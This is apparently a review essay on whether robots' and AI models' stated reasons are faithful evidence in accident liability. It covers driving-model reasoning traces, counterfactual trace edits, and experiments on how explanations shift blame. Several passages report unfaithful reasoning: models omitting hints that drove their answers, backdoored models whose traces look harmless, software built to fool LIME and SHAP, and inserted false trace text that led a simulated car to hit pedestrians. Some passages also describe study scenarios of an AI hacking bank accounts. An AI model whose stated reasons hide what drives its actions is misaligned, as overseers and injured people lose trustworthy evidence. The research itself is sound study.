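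Explanations boost a system's authority even when they are wrong. In one body of research, people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. An experiment with a simulated self-driving car used explanations to make people more comfortable with its manoeuvres, so that they would not take over. If a real car's explanations reassured a passenger in this way and the car then crashed, the manufacturer would have a weak case for blaming her for not intervening.

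Wasserman Rozen and colleagues criticize explanations meant for ordinary users and for people subject to automated decisions. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) likewise argues that a general right to explanations of algorithmic decisions is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Both criticisms are somewhat weaker after an accident, when the explanation serves as evidence. An explanation won't make the robot more careful, but its engineers might be more careful if they expect to have to explain the next accident. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think any such effect on designers is probably small, which seems too pessimistic when a manufacturer could have to pay millions in damages.

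A clue is also more useful to an injured person than to most loan applicants, because her expert can follow it up without her having to understand the software. As for respect, a message from the robot would hardly satisfy a bereaved family, but an honest account from the manufacturer might. A jury could still give a robot's account unearned authority because it is fluent, and an innocent owner could lose the case if the account is false.

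### Models in place of answers

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, show why technical explanations often provide only clues. Most work like scientific models, which are accurate only within limits. Newton's physics is accurate enough for much everyday engineering but becomes inaccurate at very large and very small scales. Similarly, a simplified model of a neural network can be reliable around one decision and misleading elsewhere, so its users need to know where it stops being reliable. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that researchers generally avoided testing for these limits.

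Many of these models give each input a single score for its importance, which can mislead even close to the original decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example of someone who takes a creature with six legs and four wings to be a bee. If she hears it has three wings, she will assume it lost one. If she hears it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She will believe it is a spider only if it has eight legs *and* no wings. No single score for "wings" can capture all this. Similarly, if a robot would have stopped only with better lighting and a cleaner lens, a court can't work out from separate scores for lighting and lens whether cleaning the lens would have been enough, and the owner's liability could depend on that.

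Someone who asks "why?" after an accident usually wants to know why the robot kept going instead of stopping, which few causes mattered, and the answers to any further questions she has. Mittelstadt and colleagues call such explanations contrastive, selective and socially interactive. An expert can work out some of the answers from a simplified model, within the range where it is accurate. She still has to choose which causes to mention, and in a lawsuit that choice is rarely neutral. The manufacturer's expert will mention the dirty lens, while the owner's expert will point out that the robot never warned anyone about it.

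### The people who trained, sold and deployed it

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that this could give the people who use such agents legal immunity where liability depends on intention. They would therefore judge the people who design, deploy and use AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* applies similar reasoning to negligence. A developer should not escape liability for an injury by arguing that what happened inside the machine was too novel or obscure to foresee.

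Criminal courts could also look at the decision to release the machine. Gervais and Nay suggest that putting a powerful system into a high-risk setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless, even if nobody foresaw the precise harm. Recklessness requires consciously disregarding a serious risk, so a prosecutor would need evidence of what people at the company knew.

These people had reasons in the full sense, and a court can ask for them. Uber's car in Tempe waited a second before emergency braking because Uber wanted to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and anyone can argue about whether that was a good reason. With a learned policy, the comparable reasons are those for choosing the training data, the collision penalty and the tests, and for deciding to sell the robot. A manufacturer that trained its delivery robot with a heavy penalty for lateness and a light one for near misses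 can be asked to justify that choice, even if it can't say why the robot crossed the cycle lane when it did.

Still, a court can't learn from the manufacturer's reasons what happened in the cycle lane. Even if the light penalty for near misses was indefensible, the robot may have hit the cyclist because a shopkeeper had loaded it far beyond its weight limit and it could not stop in time. If the robot reports that it braked as soon as it detected him, the report favors the manufacturer over the shopkeeper, so somebody has to check whether it is true.

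## Do the reasons that learned robots state match what drives their actions?

Suppose that a second before the delivery robot hit the cyclist, it had written "slowing down because a cyclist is crossing". That sentence would help the manufacturer in a dispute with the shopkeeper who overloaded the robot, but it is good evidence only if it reflects what was controlling the wheels.

Robots that write such sentences run on vision-language-action models. These models convert camera images and instructions into numbers, then write a reasoning trace one word at a time, choosing each word based on the images and the words so far. They then use the images and the trace to plan a movement, such as a path for the next few seconds. Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia, writes a one-sentence trace, for example that it will nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of its lane.

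The trace comes before the movement, so unlike a post-hoc explanation, it can influence what the robot does. But the part of the network that plans the movement also receives the images, so the trace may have little or no effect.

### Why a trace can help without being faithful

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which matches what drives the robot's actions, from functional reasoning, which improves its performance. Training is one reason reasoning can be functional without being faithful. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that written reasoning helps robot arms when it shapes the network's internal representations. A network that learns to write "the cup is behind the plate" has to represent where the cup is. It can then use that representation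 to move the arm, even if the written sentence doesn't affect the movement.

Foutter and colleagues looked for this separation in Alpamayo, a driving model. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the reasoning traces of the model before and after a round of reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a better path even where its trace was no better, and sometimes where its trace was worse.

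A model can also be good at driving but bad at answering questions about the scene, or the reverse. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models what was affecting a car's movement in real street scenes. In one scene, a green light is the reason to proceed, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if she stepped out, and a parked car is irrelevant. The models' scores on such questions had almost no correlation with how accurately they predicted the car's path (*r* = −0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 got 37% right, less than the 46% or so expected from guessing, yet its path predictions were the fourth best. (Answers in the wrong format counted as wrong, which may have lowered some scores.) A lawyer therefore can't show whether a robot drove well or badly from how sensible its answers are.

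### Five checks on a trace

Foutter and colleagues went on to measure how often a car's trace agrees with the scene, with itself and with the car's movement. They treat a driving decision as a chain:

*o* → *z*₁ → *z*₂ → *z*₃ → *a*

The observation (*o*) consists of the camera image and the car's own motion. The model writes a description of the scene (*z*₁), a justification for what it is about to do (*z*₂) and a chosen manoeuvre (*z*₃), such as "yield" or "turn right". It then produces the trajectory (*a*), the car's path over the next six seconds.

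A judge checks five pairs of items from the chain. For each pair, *R* is 1 if the two items are consistent and 0 if they aren't, and the consistency score is the product:

*F* = *R*(*o*, *z*₁) × *R*(*z*₁, *z*₂) × *R*(*z*₂, *z*₃) × *R*(*z*₃, *a*) × *R*(*z*₂, *a*)

If any pair fails, the whole score is 0. The last pair skips a step to catch mismatches that the other pairs would miss. For example, a car could choose the manoeuvre "lane keeping" and stay in its lane, which is consistent, but speed up when its justification called for slowing down.

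On their strictest definition, a trace is faithful only if each step depends on nothing but the step before. If someone overwrote "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever the image showed. Each step in such a car's trace carries forward what the earlier steps contained, so no later step should contradict an earlier one. A trace must therefore pass all five checks to be faithful, because a failure means that some step did not depend only on the one before.

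A commentary could pass every check without having influenced the car's actions. The car could calculate its path directly from the image and separately write a sensible commentary on the same scene.

The first check is also a debatable test of faithfulness, because it tests whether the description is true, and a trace can be faithful but false. For example, a car fails the check if it brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there and gives the pedestrian as its reason. The consistency score therefore partly measures whether the car is right about its surroundings.

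To improve the score, Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio, a small model that estimates whether each pair is consistent. They started with a driving model that had learned by imitating example traces and human driving. They used reinforcement learning to train one version with rewards for staying close to the human driver's path, and another with an added reward for consistency, as estimated by the critic. The training scenes came from the United States. The table shows how often each version passed on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

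| Check | Example of a failure | Supervised training only | Trajectory rewards | Trajectory and consistency rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observation and scene description** | The trace mentions a cyclist who isn't in the image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| **Scene description and justification** | The road is clear, but the car is slowing "for the queue ahead" | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| **Justification and manoeuvre** | The car should give way, but the manoeuvre is "overtake" | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
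| **Manoeuvre and trajectory** | The manoeuvre is "turn right", but the path goes straight on | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| **Justification and trajectory** | The car should slow down, but the path speeds up | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| **All five** | | **27.7%** | **43.4%** | **61.4%** |

The manoeuvre stated in the text nearly always fitted its justification, but even the best version planned a path for the car that didn't fit the justification in 29% of scenes. An investigator who judged a trace by its internal consistency would miss most of these failures.

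The gain in consistency came with a small loss of accuracy. The average distance from the human driver's path was 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 with trajectory rewards alone. That is an increase of nearly 4%, although Foutter and colleagues report about 5%. A simpler reward, in which an AI model compared each trace with a reference trace, had already raised full consistency to 57.5%, so the critic added only about four points.

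An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all these traces. It agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. But Gemini had also labelled the critic's training examples, so the winning version was in effect trained to meet the standards of the model that judged it. This could account for some of the critic's four-point advantage. It is less likely to explain the whole improvement over trajectory rewards, because the simpler reward achieved most of that improvement without the critic.

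### Hazards that should change the reasons

When something dangerous appears, a faithful car's stated reasons and movement should both change. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to insert hazards into 66 of the German scenes, including fires, falling cyclists and vehicles coming the wrong way. The version with the consistency reward responded properly in both reasoning and movement in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The low scores are more informative than the gap between them, although none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

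In one scene with an inserted cyclist, the version trained with only trajectory rewards wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing. If either car had hit the cyclist, its trace would have made its driving look more cautious than it was, and a court might have looked beyond the software for someone to blame.

The opposite mismatch was also common. In the version with the consistency reward, the car's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the car moved appropriately even though its reasoning trace did not deal properly with the hazard. Someone who read only the trace might conclude that the car had failed to detect the hazard.

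All these tests compared planned paths with recorded scenes. The models never controlled a moving car, so nobody saw how an early mistake would have affected later reasoning.

### Rewriting the trace

An investigator can find out whether a trace caused an action by changing the trace and keeping everything else the same. Consistency checks can't show this. For the delivery robot, she could replace "slowing down because a cyclist is crossing" with "the path ahead is clear" and rerun the model on the stored images. If the model still produces the same plan to slow down, the sentence didn't cause it, although the image of the cyclist may have.

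Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the reasoning text of four driving models to see whether the vehicle's path changed too. They reversed the stated decision, substituted a decision from another scene, deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. A network can react to new wording even when the meaning stays the same, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. If a paraphrase moves the path by 0.2 metres and a reversed decision moves it by 0.8, they attribute the other 0.6 metres to the change in meaning.

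For comparison, they measured how far each path moved when they blanked out the cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, the most effective change of meaning moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, or 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, barely reacted to meaning. Deleting their text or replacing it with filler had about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing what the text meant had about 3%. These models seem to need some text in the right place, but what it says hardly matters. (Blinding a car is an extreme comparison, so 19% doesn't mean that the trace contributes a fifth of each decision.)

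The same study removed objects from the camera images. The new traces no longer mentioned the missing objects, but the planned paths did not always change. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet it planned roughly the same path. If that path had led to a collision, the first trace would have been poor grounds for blaming the truck's driver.

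Manalu and colleagues also checked whether cars went in the direction they had stated. AutoVLA did in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5 did in only 71 of 155, no better than a coin toss. The second result probably exaggerates the problem. The test measured which side of its original line of travel the car ended up on, so a car that nudged right on a left-hand bend would still end up to the left. Alpamayo often describes small nudges, which this test can easily miss on a bend.

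### When agreement misleads

The driving model ORION shows why a good match between words and actions proves little. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) compared the stated intentions of three driving models with what the cars did in a simulator. ORION had the best overall match, and its words and actions agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation.

Nguyen's team then took a trace that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another drive. This shortened the planned path at 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect, and replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated, nearly doubled the reduction. ORION's words and actions agreed because both depended on the same images. A lawyer who compared the two in the log would have seen that they matched closely and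 wrongly concluded that the stated reasons drove the actions.

Alpamayo 1.5's actions matched its stated reasoning less often, but the reasoning did influence them. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning about a car ahead when the road was empty, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds than it otherwise would have. Much of the apparent mismatch arose because the vehicle braked early and was already crawling while its stated plan was still to slow down. Investigators who compare the reasoning with the car's speed at a single moment could mistake this difference in timing for unfaithfulness.

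That influence can be dangerous. When the researchers kept inserting statements that the road was clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. Without the inserted text, it always stopped. It also always stopped for a car blocking the lane, regardless of the text. The simulator's images differed from the real ones Alpamayo had trained on, which probably weakened its vision, so the text may matter less on real roads.

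A robot whose trace controls its movement gives investigators better evidence, but a mistake in the trace can injure someone. Having the robot disregard its trace reduces that risk but makes its explanations worth little. If a car like Alpamayo wrote that the road was clear and then hit someone, its maker could not dismiss the false trace as harmless commentary in a liability case, because the trace may have helped cause the collision.

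Other tests of Alpamayo 1.5 gave mixed results on whether its stated reasoning affects its driving. In a single scene, Chembu and colleagues gave it contradictory reasoning and its path didn't change. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that predicts when a reasoning trace is going wrong and steers the model towards better wording. This raised the share of correct traces from 76% to 90% and cut collisions by 30% on a set of difficult simulated drives. In one scene, the car was about to continue through a left turn because the light for traffic going straight on was green. With a corrected trace that mentioned the yellow left-turn arrow, the car slowed to a stop.

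Most plausibly, the text affects Alpamayo mainly when the right action is unclear from the images. An investigator therefore can't rely on a general finding about the model and needs to rerun it on the accident in question. This requires the stored images, the original trace, the exact version of the model and any random settings it used. She should first feed the robot's own trace back in unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 24 experiments and the output never changed, which showed that the method of inserting text was not affecting the results.

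### Robot arms

A robot arm can write a correct plan and then do something else. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an arm that plans to pick up the soup but grasps the cream cheese. In tests on familiar tasks, the plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements.

They fix this by checking each sequence of movements before the arm makes it. The robot proposes up to ten sequences for the next step of its plan, and a simulator predicts how each would end. A separate AI model compares the predicted result with the written plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. With this check, the arm succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. When the researchers changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, it succeeded only 45% of the time,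 but the next best method was more than 17% behind.

The check tests whether an action fits the plan, not whether the plan shaped the sequences that the robot proposed. The plan still has some influence on what the robot does, because the robot normally rejects movements that don't fit. The check would also leave useful evidence. If the log showed that every proposed movement had failed the check and the arm moved anyway, the manufacturer would have to explain why it allowed the movement.

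Wu and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, where predicting the result of a movement is easy. A real robot would need a good model of its surroundings, and the checking model makes mistakes about fine details of grip. The check also took about a third of a second, a delay that matters less for an arm moving tins than for a car. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) applies the same idea to driving, where the text and the path are harder to compare because the text might mention stopping behind a truck, while the path is a list of coordinates.

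Two 2026 studies changed the reasoning of the same arm-control model, DeepThinkVLA, and got very different results. Karnik and colleagues corrected the model's mistakes about what the gripper was doing. This raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding an object from 69% to 90%, but the arm completed hardly any more tasks.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used ten tasks set in the same simulated scene, so the robot arm could identify its task only from words. They corrupted the instruction, for example by changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", and then inserted the reasoning trace the model would have written from the correct instruction. This raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points over letting the model reason from the corrupted instruction. The rate was still 38 points below normal,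 so the corrupted instruction still reduced success.

The results are compatible if the text matters mainly when it supplies information missing from the images. The camera can show whether the gripper is closed but not which object the user wants. Karnik and colleagues also cite evidence that this model responds to object names in its trace but not to words about position.

Some parts of a trace may be much better evidence than others. Suppose a kitchen robot picks up a kettle instead of a cup and scalds someone. If its trace lists the kettle as the object to fetch, that is fairly good evidence that the robot had the wrong target, and investigators should look at what the user asked for and how the software interpreted the request. A report of a firm grip in the same trace would be poor evidence that the gripper was working.

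Future robots may not leave any text to examine. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words are too coarse for controlling movement, since one written step can cover many separate movements. Their robots reason in lists of numbers that never become text. On two real robots, this improved success on parts of tasks by 40% and 26% over a leading model. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that long written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving. Manufacturers may therefore have to choose between better performance and a record that people can read.

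### Explanations from outside the model

When a robot leaves no trace of how it decided, an expert can use feature attribution, which scores how important each input was to the decision. For a camera image, the result is usually a heat map. The expert might report that the delivery robot's decision depended mostly on the pixels showing the cyclist.

Another expert might get a different answer from the same robot. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found that popular explanation tools often disagree about the same decision, and that changing a tool's settings can change its answer. Usually there is no correct explanation to check them against. This may not matter much to an engineer looking for faults, but in a lawsuit the manufacturer can run several tools and present the result that helps its case. If one heat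 map highlights the cyclist and another highlights glare on the wet road, the manufacturer may present the one that highlights the glare.

A manufacturer could also design software to fool these tools. Many of them feed a model slightly altered inputs, which often look artificial. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected such inputs and discriminated by race only on real ones. A court could limit cherry-picking by making both sides agree on a tool and its settings before anyone sees the results. Rerunning the robot's own network on edited footage would be better still, because it tests whether the areas highlighted in a heat map affect the robot's choice.

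### Checking a stated reason from the inside

Language models write their reasoning traces in much the same way as these robots, and researchers have been testing the models for longer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

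A trace that omits a factor can still be true in other respects, but the omission matters in a dispute if that factor would point to a different party. For example, a delivery robot might write only about a cyclist when the weight of its load also affected how it planned to brake. The trace would then leave out the part played in the accident by the shopkeeper who loaded the robot.

Language models are most likely to reveal their reasoning when they can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, according to work that Trinh and colleagues discuss. Plenty of driving software can brake for a cyclist without writing anything, so a trace may be least reliable for the quick reactions that matter most in an accident. Someone could also tamper with the model. *Drive the Thoughts* cites research showing that a model with a hidden trigger can misbehave while its trace looks harmless.

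Researchers can check a network's stated reason against its internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a small Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it wrongly said that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. But their technique gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

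An expert could try something similar with the delivery robot, if the manufacturer handed over the network. She would look for internal activity that represents a cyclist, check whether it was present just before the collision, and suppress it to see whether the robot still planned to brake. If suppressing it stopped the braking, the cause given in the log would be real, even if the logged sentence itself had no effect on the robot's actions. Investigators would have good reason to weigh the shopkeeper's load.

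## Do explanations lead people to blame the right party?

Even if the delivery robot's explanation passes every test, and the robot did brake because it detected the cyclist, people who hear the explanation could still blame the wrong party. They might blame the robot, or decide that the cyclist should have kept out of its way, and never ask why the manufacturer trained the robot as it did.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can work against accountability in this way. The paper is about software that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire or treat first, rather than robots. It reports no new experiment and bases its argument on philosophy and other researchers' findings.

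According to a view drawn from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, we blame people in response to the reasons behind their conduct. A machine that states its reasons therefore looks like something we can blame. Explanations can also make the machine seem more capable and its actions more deliberate. Research on how people judge each other links both impressions to greater blame.

Explanations can also make it seem that the people affected had control they lacked. If a bank's software tells a man it refused him a loan because he had too little collateral, it may seem that he could have changed the outcome, even if he had no way to get more collateral. A home robot that knocks someone over might truthfully explain that it would have missed her if she had stood still. Others may then think she caused the accident, even though she could not have known that standing still would prevent it.

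Designers can exploit both effects because they choose what an explanation mentions. A manufacturer could have its robot emphasize the user's mistakes or present the company's design choices as the robot's own decisions. Lima and colleagues add that users may take blame that belongs to designers, because users are closer to the harm. These claims are plausible but need to be tested in experiments.

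### Experiments that varied the explanation

The most relevant experiment with a robot is Kim and Hinds's *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), which drew on observations of a delivery robot in a hospital. The experiment varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People blamed a more autonomous robot more, and blamed themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained itself, they blamed the other participants less, but not the robot. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

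This partly supports Lima and colleagues, since the explanation reduced the blame placed on people without changing the robot's share. But reducing people's blame is a mistake only if they deserved it. The results also cover only the robot and the people taking part, not the robot's manufacturer.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) later tested the idea on software in three online studies with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer who applied for a job and was rejected by the company's AI system. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, said she lacked experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it each deserved. The other two studies, with 406 and 538 people, used a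 story about a hospital AI system that gave a patient low priority. The patient either got treatment after a long wait or died.

Across the three studies, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the system, the developer or the user. A discriminatory explanation increased blame of the developer and, to a lesser extent, the user, but not of the system. A patient's death increased blame of the hospital more than of the developer or the system.

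These results count equally against the prediction that a machine attracts blame by giving reasons and the hope that explanations alone lead people to blame the responsible humans. The effect depended on what the explanation revealed. By analogy, "I stopped because my path was blocked" might change nobody's mind about a robot, whereas "I do not stop for people who are lying down" could turn listeners against its manufacturer. Still, participants read a single sentence on a screen, and a robot that speaks to people at the scene may affect them more.

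Some designers have openly tried to influence how accountable a machine seems. In a 2021 project, *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances*, Kianzad, Kim and colleagues showed 15 people videos of a voice-controlled washing machine that failed to get clothes clean. The team included a Samsung researcher. In one version the machine chose the cycle itself. In others it recommended two options, explained several options in detail, or followed orders. Participants ranked the machine that followed orders as the least accountable.

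The paper's abstract suggests that the machine also seemed less accountable when it justified its recommendations, but the statistical tests don't bear this out. They found no significant difference between the version that chose for itself and the two that gave advice. With only 15 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. One participant did feel that if the machine had explained the consequences beforehand, a failure "should be your fault instead of the machine". (The same participant also thought that a machine should answer for wasting people's time with long instructions.)

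Kianzad and colleagues advise designers to consider having machines justify the choices they offer, partly because this may help manage how accountable they seem. This is fairly harmless when the choices are about laundry, but a robot manufacturer could follow the same advice to avoid blame it deserved.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a robot's explanation and separately measured how much people blamed its manufacturer, owner and user. For now, anyone predicting how a robot's explanation would divide blame among them has to extrapolate from studies of hiring software, hospital software and a washing machine.

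### Whom people blame when a machine is involved

Other experiments have compared how much people blame humans and machines, without testing explanations. For cars, the results conflict. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the system less than the human. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises both studies and notes that the result depends on what a study compares. The jury in the Key Largo case held the driver about twice as responsible as Tesla, which is consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding, but the jurors had heard weeks of evidence, which no experiment provides.

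*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites Zhai and colleagues, who found that people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. It also cites Li and colleagues, who found that people gave manufacturers and the government more responsibility for a crash when an autonomous vehicle caused it than when a human driver did. So lay people do sometimes hold the company behind a machine responsible. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) also reviews research in which people blamed service robots less than the firms deploying them.

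In other settings, people put much of the blame on the robot. Furlough and colleagues found that people usually blamed a robot if they believed it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it, according to NC State University. Prosecutors may see things differently, since the only person convicted over the Tempe crash was a human monitor. *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (University of Washington, 2012) describes an experiment in which a talking humanoid called Robovie wrongly scored a scavenger hunt and denied participants a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame. The result doesn't show how much Robovie's talking contributed to that blame.

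People also expect machines to give reasons. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with 200 people each, using bail cases adapted from real Florida records. In the first experiment, an AI system or a person gave advice on bail, and in the second, one or the other made the decision. Participants wanted both the AI system and the person to justify themselves, and blamed them about equally. They also held the AI system as liable as a human to compensate those harmed, though it has no money to pay with. The experiments didn't vary the justification, so they can't show how it affects blame.

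### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

A court can't make a robot pay, so if jurors blame the robot, they have to move that blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied this by asking 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four stories about generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

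Thirty-six percent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. Three of them at first divided the blame for a leaked manuscript identically, giving the system 15%, and then moved that 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First verdict of all three** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| **Juror who moved it all to the company** | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
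| **Juror who kept the others' proportions** | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| **Juror who moved it to the victim and user** | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, she could recover $90,000 under the first juror's revised verdict but only $75,000 under the last juror's. Under the stricter American rule of contributory negligence, any fault on her part could leave her with nothing.

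In 73% of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI system, jurors moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. That figure falls to 27% if we count only verdicts in which one of them received more than a proportional increase. Some of these jurors may have been right, because the researchers wrote two of the four stories so that the company did not contribute to the harm. But the experiment suggests that telling a jury to leave a robot out of its verdict may not be enough. If an explanation has persuaded jurors that the robot was at fault, they could shift some of its blame to the person it injured.

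The experiment gives little support to the idea that people blame a machine because they think it has a mind. Participants who thought the AI systems they use every day had more self-control, or more capacity for pain and pleasure, blamed the system in the story only slightly more, if at all. But they rated familiar software, and the result might be different for a humanlike robot that apologises.

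### Witnesses and judges

Accident investigators told Salvini and colleagues that witnesses tend to describe social robots as if they were alive. This habit can misdirect blame. If a witness says that a delivery robot "got impatient" and pushed past a pedestrian, she gives the robot a motive, which draws attention away from the people who set its speed and its penalty for lateness. An investigator should ask her how fast the robot was going, how close it came to the pedestrian and whether it made any sound, and record her impression separately.

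Salvini and colleagues also point out that a robot able to express emotion can influence how witnesses feel about it. Witnesses may even mistake the most lifelike robots for people. In research by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, people who saw an android for about two seconds could not tell that it was an android. Investigators who relied on such a witness might look for a person who didn't exist.

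Salvini and colleagues warn that judges may trust a robot's explanation too much. They base this on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, which researchers have studied in aviation and in medical decision software. Salvini and colleagues didn't test it on judges, but their warning is plausible because a robot's explanation has none of the hesitation that might make a listener doubt a person. The danger is greatest for an owner or user who can't afford an expert to challenge the explanation.

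### Can experts or better wording correct the blame?

Supporters of explanations can reply that experts can correct the mistakes lay people make. The investigations of the Uber and Cruise crashes lend this some support, because the investigators worked from logs, video and company documents, so a robot's wording had little chance to mislead them. But in many American cases a jury divides the fault after the experts have finished, and none of these experiments tested whether expert evidence changes how jurors divide it.

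Expert scrutiny also cannot help an injured person who blames herself and never makes a claim. Rose's robot had asked her several times for help with its connection, so she could easily conclude that her long wait on the kitchen floor was her own fault. In that case, no expert would examine the robot's design.

Another remedy is for explanations to name the people who made a design choice. Besides saying that it had lost its connection, Rose's robot could add that its manufacturer had given it no other way to call for help. In their 2022 paper, Lima and colleagues recommend that explanations avoid presenting the software as an agent, and suggest that the law might require explanations to state that the software has no intentions. They also want companies to test explanations on the people who will receive them, and the law to set out each party's duties in advance.

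Evidence for naming the developer or user in an explanation is limited. In the 2023 studies by Lima and colleagues, about four in ten participants mentioned the developer or user when justifying how much they blamed the AI system, and these participants blamed the system less than the others did. But they blamed the developer more in only one of the three studies. They also chose to mention the developer or user themselves, so an explanation that names either might not have the same effect.

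*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) came closer to a test. In its basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Fifty people rated the system's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45. In a later study, 78 people read a version in which the developer had skipped safety tests. They judged the developer to be a major cause and blamed the user less than people who had read the story without a developer, even though this user had left the system unsupervised. They blamed the AI system about as much.

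Adding the developer to the story therefore reduced blame of the user but not of the machine. That would be fair to Rose, but it could let off a shopkeeper who had overloaded a delivery robot. Carro and Lagnado got a similar result without adding any people. When they described the AI system as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, participants gave the user an average blame rating of 28, compared with 50 in a separate group that read about a single system. An explanation that lists a robot's faulty modules separately might therefore reduce blame of its user, whatever the user had done.

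Disclaimers can have unintended effects too. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how people respond to manipulative chatbot designs. Some participants took warnings such as "this is an AI system" as the company's attempt to deflect blame. When people overlooked the manipulation or thought it normal, they more often held the chatbot or its users responsible. If the same is true of robots, manufacturers are more likely to escape blame when people don't notice that the robots' explanations are slanted.

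Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to build robots that don't mention them. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites earlier work in which robots kept users' trust better by accepting responsibility for errors than by blaming something else. Its example, "There was a failure in my speech module", sounds candid but names a component rather than the company that chose it. A regulator could require robots to name the company, but explanations that always named the manufacturer and never the owner would also be slanted.

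Most of these experiments measure whom people blame but not whether they blame the right party, because the invented stories have no agreed culprit. Staged accidents like those of RoboTIPS would make a better test if the organisers scripted one person to be clearly at fault. They could show the same accident to several mock juries, give each a different explanation from the robot, and see which juries blamed the party at fault.
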